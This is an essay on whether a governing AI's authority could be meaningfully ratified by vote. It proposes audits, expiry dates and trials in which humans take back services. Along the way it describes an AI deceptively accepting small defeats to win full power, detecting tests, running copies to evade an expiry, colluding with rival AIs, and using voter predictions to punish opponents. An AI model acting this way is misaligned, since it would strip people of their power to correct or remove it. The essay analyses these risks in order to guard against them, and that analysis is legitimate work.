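In a free vote, people can say no without losing anything essential. Stanger (2026) complains in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that people who rely on today's AI companies already have "no exit and no voice". A user who switches companies loses the months of conversations and corrections that made her assistant useful to her, but she can at least start again elsewhere. A population whose AI ran the water supply, hospitals and pension payments might have no alternative.

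This dependence could grow without any threat or plan. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that if an AI governs well in one field, elected legislatures may sensibly give it another, and then another. Each decision is democratic, but together they leave human institutions with less and less to do. Engineers retire and nobody trains replacements. The reversion point therefore gets worse every year, and voters would accept more and more to avoid it.

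If the AI would shut down the hospitals it runs after a no vote, it would be threatening voters, and a yes vote would not count as ratification. If it were willing to hand the hospitals over but nobody else could run them, voters would face a hard situation rather than a threat. But the AI would have helped create that situation by taking over the work, just as Louis-Napoleon's coup helped create the situation his voters faced.

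A vote against the AI need not end the services it provides. Nurses keep working when voters remove a government, and an AI could go on running the power grid under the orders of elected ministers. This would be an improvement, provided that the ministers could tell when to overrule it. Rost discusses a small-scale example, *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, but did not let the program decide sentences. He thinks a program can be kept to advising when it is only modestly more capable than the judges, because they can still form their own view of the case. But a minister who could not check the AI's warning of blackouts would probably do whatever it advised, so the vote would have changed little beyond who signed the orders.

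Holding the vote early, before people forget how to manage without the AI, would make it easier for them to reject it. But voters would have had less time to find out how the AI governs.

### Prediction

A secret ballot protects voters by keeping a ruler from finding out how they voted and punishing them for it. An AI that had read a voter's messages for years might guess her vote without seeing the ballot. Rost thinks an AI of this kind would understand people far better than they understood it, although he does not measure how well it could predict them.

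Suppose 200 of 1,000 voters vote no, and the AI correctly guesses 90% of the votes on each side. Its list of opponents would include 180 of the 200 people who voted no and 80 of the 800 who voted yes. An opponent would be nine times as likely as a supporter to be on the list. If the AI, or the people who control it, used the list to decide who got a job, opposing the AI's rule would be dangerous even though nobody had opened a ballot.

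This threatens the secret ballot only indirectly. The AI bases its guess on the voter's opinions and habits, not her ballot, so voting no won't put her on the list and voting yes won't take her off it. A voter who understood this could still vote as she liked. The harm would come earlier, because she would have a reason to hide her opinions every day from the AI and from any friend who might mention them in a message. People would misrepresent their views long before the campaign began, and might never learn how many others agreed with them.

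Uruguay's generals misjudged what voters would accept. An AI that could accurately forecast the result could also ask for no more power than voters would grant, and wait to hold the vote until it would win.

A well-aligned AI would not punish anyone for voting no, and it could let somebody else choose the date and the question. This answers the objection only if voters believe it, because someone who wrongly fears losing her job for voting no is hardly freer to refuse than someone whose fear is correct.

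An AI with good forecasts might also claim that it didn't need a vote. Chwang describes a view on which interference is justified if it is reasonable to expect that the person will later consent, even if she never does. The officer at the bridge could rely on this view. An AI that correctly predicted a 70 per cent yes vote might likewise say that it already had any authority the vote could give it. But the officer acted on a prediction because he had no time to ask, whereas an AI that has governed for five years has had time. Relying on a forecast also takes the decision away from the voters, who might change their minds during the campaign.

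### Trusting the AI to run the vote

People would want the vote to show whether they could trust the AI, but if it keeps the electoral roll, answers their questions and counts the ballots, they must already trust it to believe the result. A dishonest AI that was good enough at inventing records would announce the same orderly vote, with no sign of fraud, as an honest one. Observers who relied on software the AI had written could not tell the two apart.

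Stanger sees a version of this problem in the Oversight Board that Facebook set up in 2020 to review its decisions about what users may post. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. She concludes that such a board can examine only what the company allows, and only for as long as the company keeps it.

Even a cautious plan can let the AI influence the decision about its own future. Forethought recommends that the first AGI project work under an interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years. One reason it gives is that people will design a permanent world government better with help from AGI and superintelligence. That is probably true, but the AI's advice would then shape the terms on which people decide how much power it should keep.

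Developers could try to escape the circle by publishing the rules that the AI must follow, including a duty to accept a vote against it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document of this general kind, describes the values and behaviour the company intends its AI system, Claude, to have. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude's character. The company acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals, and it promises to be open about the differences. Voters could therefore learn the developers' intentions from a published duty to give up power, but not whether the AI would fulfil it.

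An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare argues that Anthropic's framing overstates the legitimacy of Claude's constitution and plays down where the power to shape AI behaviour really lies. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, argues that the constitution does not govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. If so, what Claude may do for the military depends on the company's contracts and decisions. Voters asked to ratify a governing AI would face the same problem, because a yes vote would also give power to whoever could retrain the AI or rewrite its rules.

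The circularity is weaker when a vote goes against the AI's interest, because that result is easier to believe. If the AI lost a vote on some limited power and gave that power up, people would learn more than from any vote in its favor. Several such defeats might give them good grounds for trusting it with a vote on its whole rule. However, an AI may behave well while people are testing it and pursue other goals once they stop, which AI researchers call deceptive alignment. A patient AI of this kind would accept every small defeat in order to win the vote on its whole rule. People could also handle some parts of the process without the AI, such as counting paper ballots.

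### Rost's six conditions

The problems of persuasion, dependence, prediction and circularity are more serious when the AI is much more capable than the people voting on it. Rost thinks political theory has always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, so citizens can follow a ruler's reasons, judge his results and notice when he abuses his power. To see what happens without that assumption, he imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. Elected bodies keep all other powers, the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate, and the people have a constitutional right to suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its authority. This is a much more favourable case than an AI that took full control and asked for approval later.

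He applies six conditions, drawn from political theory and AI safety research, and treats each as necessary:

| Condition | What it requires | Main problem under a superintelligent AI | What a remedy would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible right to govern, with reasons that citizens can assess | Citizens cannot follow its reasoning | New political theory |
| Non-domination | People can contest and control what it does | It could interfere in their lives at will, even if it never did | New political theory |
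| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government cannot | It does almost everything better, so its powers keep growing | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Government survives its failure | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |
| Accountability | It explains itself and faces penalties | Overseers cannot judge its explanations or be sure that penalties will work | Mainly technical progress |
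| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a system able to resist | Technical progress, though this is disputed |

Rost calls the problems with legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural failures, meaning they would arise however engineers built the AI. He thinks institutional design might remedy two of them. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate, which would protect subsidiarity, and several AIs that checked one another could make the system more resilient. No redesign of this kind would solve the problems with legitimacy or non-domination. His argument is entirely theoretical, and he doesn't claim that anyone will build such a system.

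In his account, later ratification is one way the AI's limits would wear away. In a pandemic or a financial collapse, people would press the AI to act beyond its mandate. The ability that made it useful would also make it likely to succeed, and people would then probably approve what it had done. Even if each approval were sincere and well founded, they would end up with an AI whose powers nobody had ever decided to grant as a whole.

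One objection is that Rost reaches his result by definition, because he applies standards from democratic and republican theory to a ruler he has defined as far beyond human understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions; central banks, for example, largely satisfy accountability. This shows that the conditions can be met, but his conclusion that the AI would lack legitimacy still depends heavily on his definition. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access to it. He accepts that if a superintelligence's reasoning were merely hidden, the problem of legitimacy would become a technical one.

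Voters may also need less than Rost asks for. People judge a central bank by inflation and employment, though few could follow its models, and they might judge an AI by its results in the same way. Rost takes this possibility seriously, but thinks a superintelligence would change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and that it could influence the measures people used to judge it. His doubts are strongest for complicated matters such as economic policy, but a voter can tell without any model whether the police have arrested her neighbour for criticising the AI.

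Non-domination is harder for a vote to secure. Rost takes the idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it. An AI that lost a plebiscite and stepped down would have respected the voters' decision, but if nobody could have made it leave, the voters would have been relying on its goodwill. Uruguayans also relied on their generals' goodwill in 1980, but they had some hope of removing them if they refused to go, because generals quarrel, grow old and need soldiers to obey them.

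## How a vote on a governing AI could be made meaningful

People voting on a governing AI would need to hope, as Uruguayans did, that they could remove rulers who ignored a "no" vote. Most of the work of making that hope realistic would come before the vote.

The procedure below has five steps. The methods for checking the count come from established research on voting machines. The rest, including the order of the steps and the numbers in them, is a proposal that nobody has tried.

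| Step | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| People take some services back from the AI and run them | Dependence | Whether the AI would give up the rest |
| People independent of the AI set the date, the question and the campaign rules | Persuasion | Years of earlier influence |
| An elected convention amends the terms before the public votes | Take-it-or-leave-it offers | A small group for the AI to win over |
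| Voters mark paper ballots, which people count and check by hand | Trusting the AI to run the vote | How voters came to their opinions |
| The AI's authority expires unless voters renew it | Lasting mistakes | Who enforces a no |

The proposal protects voters least against prediction, because a paper ballot can't stop an AI from guessing how someone will vote. People could reduce the danger by taking decisions about jobs, benefits and policing away from the AI before the campaign starts, but many voters would still worry about what it knew.

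### Before the vote

West Papua's vote failed to meet the conditions in the UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members* (1960). The resolution says free political institutions should come before a vote because they give people "the capacity to make a responsible choice". Under a governing AI, that capacity would include ministers and courts that can work without it, and enough engineers and nurses who know how to do the AI's jobs.

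The only convincing way to find out whether people could manage without a governing AI is to try. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, a personal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "walkaway test" from the cryptocurrency world, which a system passes if it would keep working after the foundation behind it disappeared. To test a governing AI this way, people could choose two regions out of twenty by lot and run the water, power and hospitals there for three months without it. If failures went above a limit fixed in advance, they would train more staff and try again. Mistakes could kill people, so they should begin with the services where a failure does least harm.

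A successful trial would show that people can do the work, but not that the AI would let them do it after a no vote. Election officials have a similar problem when they run test votes on a few machines during an election. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) points out that malicious code can pass such a test if it receives a signal that it is being tested. A governing AI would know that a three-month trial was a trial. People should therefore keep running some of the services they take back, which leaves less for the AI to surrender later.

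The people who write the question and run the campaign should not owe their positions to the AI or its developers. People with that independence might be hard to find after five years of the AI's rule. Choosing them by lot would help, because persuasion cannot affect a random draw, though the AI could still try to persuade the people selected. In Ireland, a similar body of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended in 2017 that the constitutional ban on abortion be replaced, and about two-thirds of voters agreed to remove it the following year. Such a body could set the date of the vote a year in advance, so that the AI could not wait until it expected to win.

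The proposal could also limit the AI's campaigning by letting it answer questions only in public and in short written statements, with equal space for its human opponents. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. Voters would lose the patient private tutoring that made the hopeful case attractive, but they would all hear the same claims and could check them together. These rules would cover only the last few months, so they could not undo what the AI had taught people in the years before.

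### A popular vote or a convention

A popular vote lets everyone take part, but they can only accept or reject a finished offer. On the earlier scale of a ruler's power from 0 to 100, a voter who prefers 50 and fears that rejection would mean 10 will accept anything up to 90. An elected convention that could amend the terms might settle near 50. It could also decide each power separately, leaving the AI in charge of the power grid but removing it from the courts. The American conventions of 1788 could recommend amendments but had to accept or reject the text as it stood, so this convention would need more power than they had.

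A convention, however, is easier to capture. In a convention of 300 delegates, the AI would need to win over only 151, and it could spend months studying each delegate. If the delegates were as evenly divided as New York's were in 1788, it might need to change only two votes.

The proposal combines a convention with a public vote. The convention meets without the AI, publishes its reasons and amends the terms, and the public then votes on the amended text. Voters can still reject the text if the AI has captured the convention. Even if they have only a rough idea of what they want, the convention will at least have given them a better text to judge. This only works if the AI and its developers have agreed beforehand to accept amendments they dislike.

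### Checking the count without the AI

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed a standard for voting machines. A system is software-independent if people can detect any change to the result caused by a hidden fault or tampering in its software, without having to trust that software.

To apply the standard, Rivest suggests imagining an enemy who can secretly replace every program the system uses. The system fails if the enemy could then change the result without being detected. Voters under a governing AI would have to treat this enemy as a real possibility, since the AI might have written all the programs. A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails the test, while a scanner that reads paper ballots passes because people can recount the paper.

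Rivest calls a voting system strongly software-independent if people can detect a wrong result and correct it without holding the election again. Paper ballots make this possible. An AI that had cheated in one vote might not allow another, so detecting the fraud would not be enough.

In the proposal, people count every ballot by hand at the polling station while both campaigns watch. They post the total on the door, so anyone can add up the totals. Voters also sign a paper register. Rivest, writing about electronic registers, notes that without a paper one nobody can check whether the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted.

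A different group of people would then check the announced result with a risk-limiting audit, in which they examine randomly chosen ballots. If the announced outcome is wrong, such an audit has a large, preset chance of continuing until they have examined every ballot (Rivest, 2017, *ClipAudit*). With a risk limit of 10 per cent, the audit would miss a wrong outcome at most one time in ten.

He gives the example of 50,000 ballots with an announced result of 60 per cent to 40. Suppose the 60 per cent are votes to keep the AI. Bravo, a common audit method, starts with a score of 1. Each yes ballot multiplies the score by 1.2, which is the announced yes share divided by one half, and each no ballot multiplies it by 0.8. *RAIRE* (2019), a paper on auditing ranked-choice elections, gives the stopping rule. The auditors accept the result once the score exceeds 10, which is 1 divided by the risk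 limit.

If the first 114 ballots contain 68 yes votes and 46 no votes, the score is about 8.4. If the next ballot is a yes, the score rises to about 10.1 and the audit ends, with 115 of the 50,000 ballots checked.

The rule works because the score has no tendency to grow when the vote was really a tie. Yes and no ballots are then equally likely, and the average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1. A score that starts at 1 and has no tendency to grow has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10. If the no side had really won, the chance would be smaller still.

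Auditors need roughly 2 ln(1/α)/m² ballots, where α is the risk limit and m is the margin as a fraction of the votes. The formula gives 115 for this example, and about 345 with a risk limit of one in a thousand, which seems more suitable for a decision of this importance. A close result needs many more. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) puts the average at about 2,400 when the margin and the risk limit are both 5 per cent. The total number of ballots cast hardly affects this number, so a few hundred could be enough for a large country if the margin was wide.

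Bravo would also help expose an exaggerated majority. If officials announced 70 per cent when the true figure was 60, the audit would very probably lead to a full hand count, even though yes had won. Rivest treats this as a drawback, because the extra work does not change the winner. In a vote on a governing AI it would be an advantage, since rulers have often inflated majorities they already had.

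An audit of the vote depends on the paper ballots. Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020) lists what every risk-limiting audit needs: ballots marked by voters, a list of where the ballots are, random selection, a secure chain of custody and examination by hand. The auditors should choose the ballots by throwing dice in public, because an AI that supplied the random numbers could steer them away from ballots it had forged. People from both campaigns should guard the ballot boxes from the moment voting ends.

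End-to-end verifiable voting lets each voter check that her own ballot reached the count, which a sample cannot do. She receives a coded receipt, which doesn't reveal her choice, and looks for the same code on a public list. Anyone can then confirm mathematically that the announced total follows from the list. But almost everyone would need software to do this, and an AI able to break the code might read people's votes from the list. It would be safer to rely on paper, and to add coded receipts only if independent experts had good reason to trust the code.

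These methods can show that the total matches the ballots, but not why people voted as they did. Rivest's standard doesn't cover even software that displays one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters, because there is no correct outcome to protect until the voter has made her choice. If an AI had chosen people's news for five years, it would have helped form the opinions behind their votes, and a perfect audit would show only that officials had counted those votes correctly.

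### Who should vote

A vote on a world government could give one vote to each person or one to each country. Suppose ten countries have 1,000 voters between them. One has 550 voters, three have 110 each and six have 20 each. If each person has a vote, the largest country can impose the AI on the other nine. If each country has a vote, the six smallest can impose it on everyone with 11 yes votes in each, a total of 66 of the 1,000 voters.

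Switzerland and Australia require a double majority to change their constitutions. In Switzerland, most voters and most cantons must approve the change, and in Australia, a majority of voters nationally and a majority in most states must do so. The same rule would prevent both results in the example, but a country that voted no could still be governed by the AI.

The American founders' rule was fairer to those who refused, because the Constitution bound only the states that ratified it. A country that rejected the AI should likewise keep its own government, and the others should not use trade to pressure it into changing its mind, the way the United States pressured Rhode Island. It might also need protection. If the AI had already disarmed every country, as in Forethought's scenario, the country could not defend its choice. The AI might still stop it from attacking others, but that would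 be self-defence by the countries under the AI and would not make the AI its government.

Minorities within a country usually cannot leave in this way. Giving every group a veto would let any of them block a government that the rest wanted, while a simple majority could vote for an AI that took away a minority's rights. The proposal therefore includes some protections that a vote cannot remove, such as the right to take part in the next vote. People who think the majority is sovereign will object to this limit on what it can authorise.

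Digital minds would make any electorate harder to define. If 600 human voters oppose the AI and 400 support it, the AI could win by adding 201 copies of a digital supporter. People could limit the electoral roll to minds that existed before anyone proposed the vote, but the AI might have made the copies by then. They could give all copies of one mind a single vote, but copies that have lived apart for years may have become different people. The AI could also create thousands of distinct minds that liked being governed by it.

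Excluding all digital minds would be simple, but if some of them were conscious and lived under the AI's laws, it would repeat the mistake of the Rhode Island reformers who demanded the vote for themselves and denied it to Black men. A better rule might count humans and digital minds separately and require a majority in each group. The AI would then gain nothing in the human count by creating supporters, and digital minds who objected to its rule could still vote against it. But somebody else could create digital opponents to block approval, so people would still need to decide which minds were independent enough to vote, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

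### Renewal, expiry and enforcement

A single yes vote could bind people who were children at the time, or not yet born. The UN resolution of 1960 allows a territory to join another state permanently, but it also describes a looser arrangement, free association, in which the people keep "the freedom to modify the status of that territory". Approval of a governing AI should follow the looser model.

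In the proposal, the AI's authority ends after eight years unless a new convention and a new popular vote renew it. Someone who was ten at the first vote could vote in the next one. Expiry protects people better than a right to demand a vote, because an AI that delayed the renewal vote would lose its authority.

Requiring renewal votes would also make it harder for an AI to stay in power. If it had a 90 per cent chance of winning each vote and the results were independent, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of winning ten in a row. The fall-back would always be human government, so the AI would not have the advantage that repeated votes gave a proposer earlier, when each proposal that passed became the new fall-back.

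Voting only once seems more dangerous than voting frequently with a system this powerful, because people who made a mistake would have no regular way to correct it. The argument for a single vote is that frequent votes would give the AI a reason to campaign all the time, and it might neglect work that takes decades to show results.

Renewal votes would become less free if people grew more dependent on the AI between votes, so people would need to repeat the trial of running services themselves before each vote. If they failed the trial, letting the AI's authority expire could shut down hospitals that only the AI could run, but extending all of its authority would reward it for making people dependent. The proposal would extend its authority only over the services people had failed to run, for one year at a time, and on condition that it trained people to replace it.

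An expiry date is useful only if someone can enforce it. Guinea-Bissau's junta stayed past its one-year term by postponing elections. People could try to prevent an AI from doing the same by keeping physical control of its computers' electricity supply, by making it depend on keys that human officials have to renew, or by having rival AI systems watch it. Each method could fail, since the AI might run copies elsewhere, the officials might seize power, and the rival systems might cooperate with it.

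If nobody could enforce a no, the expiry date would be a promise that the AI might not keep. People should therefore vote while they can still switch the system off. An AI already beyond anyone's control would have to give people enough control to enforce a no before it asked for their approval.

### Could a prediction replace the vote?

All these safeguards are slow and expensive, so an AI might offer to predict how everyone would vote instead. A forecast could include people too ill, busy or frightened to vote. The AI could update it daily and make a separate one for each of its powers, so people would not have to accept or reject them all at once.

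Researchers have begun to test how well language models predict individuals, in simulations often called digital twins. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a long-running survey of Dutch households. They gave three models information about 500 people and asked them to predict answers that those people had given later. GPT-5.4 chose exactly the right answer this often:

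| What the model knew about the person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.8% |
| 34 background facts, such as age and income | 50.7% |
| Those facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% |
| All of this and the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% |

Knowing a great deal about someone improved the prediction by only about five percentage points. The best model reached 53.6 per cent. The models predicted people with common patterns of answers best and those with rare patterns worst, which is worrying if the people a government most needs to hear from hold unusual views.

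The personal information helped much more with the overall distribution of answers, but a correct total can include many individual mistakes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters support the AI, and a program with no information about any of them labels 600 at random as supporters. Its total is exactly right, but on average it labels only 52 per cent of the voters correctly. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly reports that, on personality tests, models often achieved a low average error by keeping their predictions close to what is typical of people in general, and that their individual predictions were convincing in only a few cases.

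More data does not automatically solve this. Twin-2K-500, a dataset published in 2025, contains more than two thousand people's answers to 500 questions, but *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) warns that even this breadth "does not by itself yield a faithful twin". *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) aims more modestly for twins that are "close enough" to be useful, for example to companies studying their customers. That may be enough for market research, but a voter is entitled to have her own opinion counted, not that of someone similar.

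These results are weak evidence of what a governing AI could do. More capable models already exist, answers to a yes-or-no question are easier to predict than answers to many survey questions, and such an AI might have years of each person's messages. It might one day predict nearly every vote correctly.

Even if a governing AI correctly predicted how people would vote, it would not have obtained their consent. If a man correctly predicts that a woman would accept his proposal, they are still not engaged until he asks and she says yes. She may refuse for a reason he hadn't thought of, or for no reason, and her answer settles the matter. A voter who disagrees with a forecast cannot change its result. Nor can anyone audit the forecast like an election, because there are no ballots to check it against unless people actually vote.

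### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, went further than predicting votes. He wanted a superintelligence to work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they wished to be. He begins with a man named Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A follows his request without giving him the diamond he wants.

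Yudkowsky proposed this as a starting goal for an AI, not as a way to ratify a government, but a governing AI could use it instead of asking people. The best argument for it is that real votes reflect people's mistakes. Voters may be misinformed or frightened, and whole societies have approved of slavery. An AI that followed people's present wishes might preserve errors they would later regret. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require much stronger agreement to act than to hold back, and to stop if people's wishes were too confused to extrapolate. He expected people to take over by direct voting once they were wise enough.

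But Fred may disagree with the extrapolated Fred. Yudkowsky himself says that between humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. He thinks the rule is different for a superintelligence, partly because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere in one another's lives. An AI might do better on both counts, but voters could not check that it had, and the AI would be judging whether they wanted it to rule.

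The method could also produce results that people would not accept from an election. In Yudkowsky's first version, a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. He admits that if four-fifths of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might disenfranchise the rest. His remedy is a kind of ratification by one person, a "Last Judge" who sees the outcome beforehand and can only approve or stop it. He also thought that the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, so that they would learn to think for themselves, but voters would need to see that reasoning if they were asked to ratify its rule.

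Yudkowsky says the result would have "no moral authority" and anyone who disagreed with it would have no duty to change their mind. That makes it a poor substitute for a vote, which is supposed to give the losers a reason to accept the outcome.

Presumed consent has a proper use when people cannot be asked, as with the officer at the unsafe bridge. An AI could similarly act on a forecast during a sudden disaster, or for people not yet born. It could also use forecasts to warn that support had fallen. Under the proposal, a forecast of a majority against the AI would bring the next vote forward, but a forecast in its favour could not cancel a vote.
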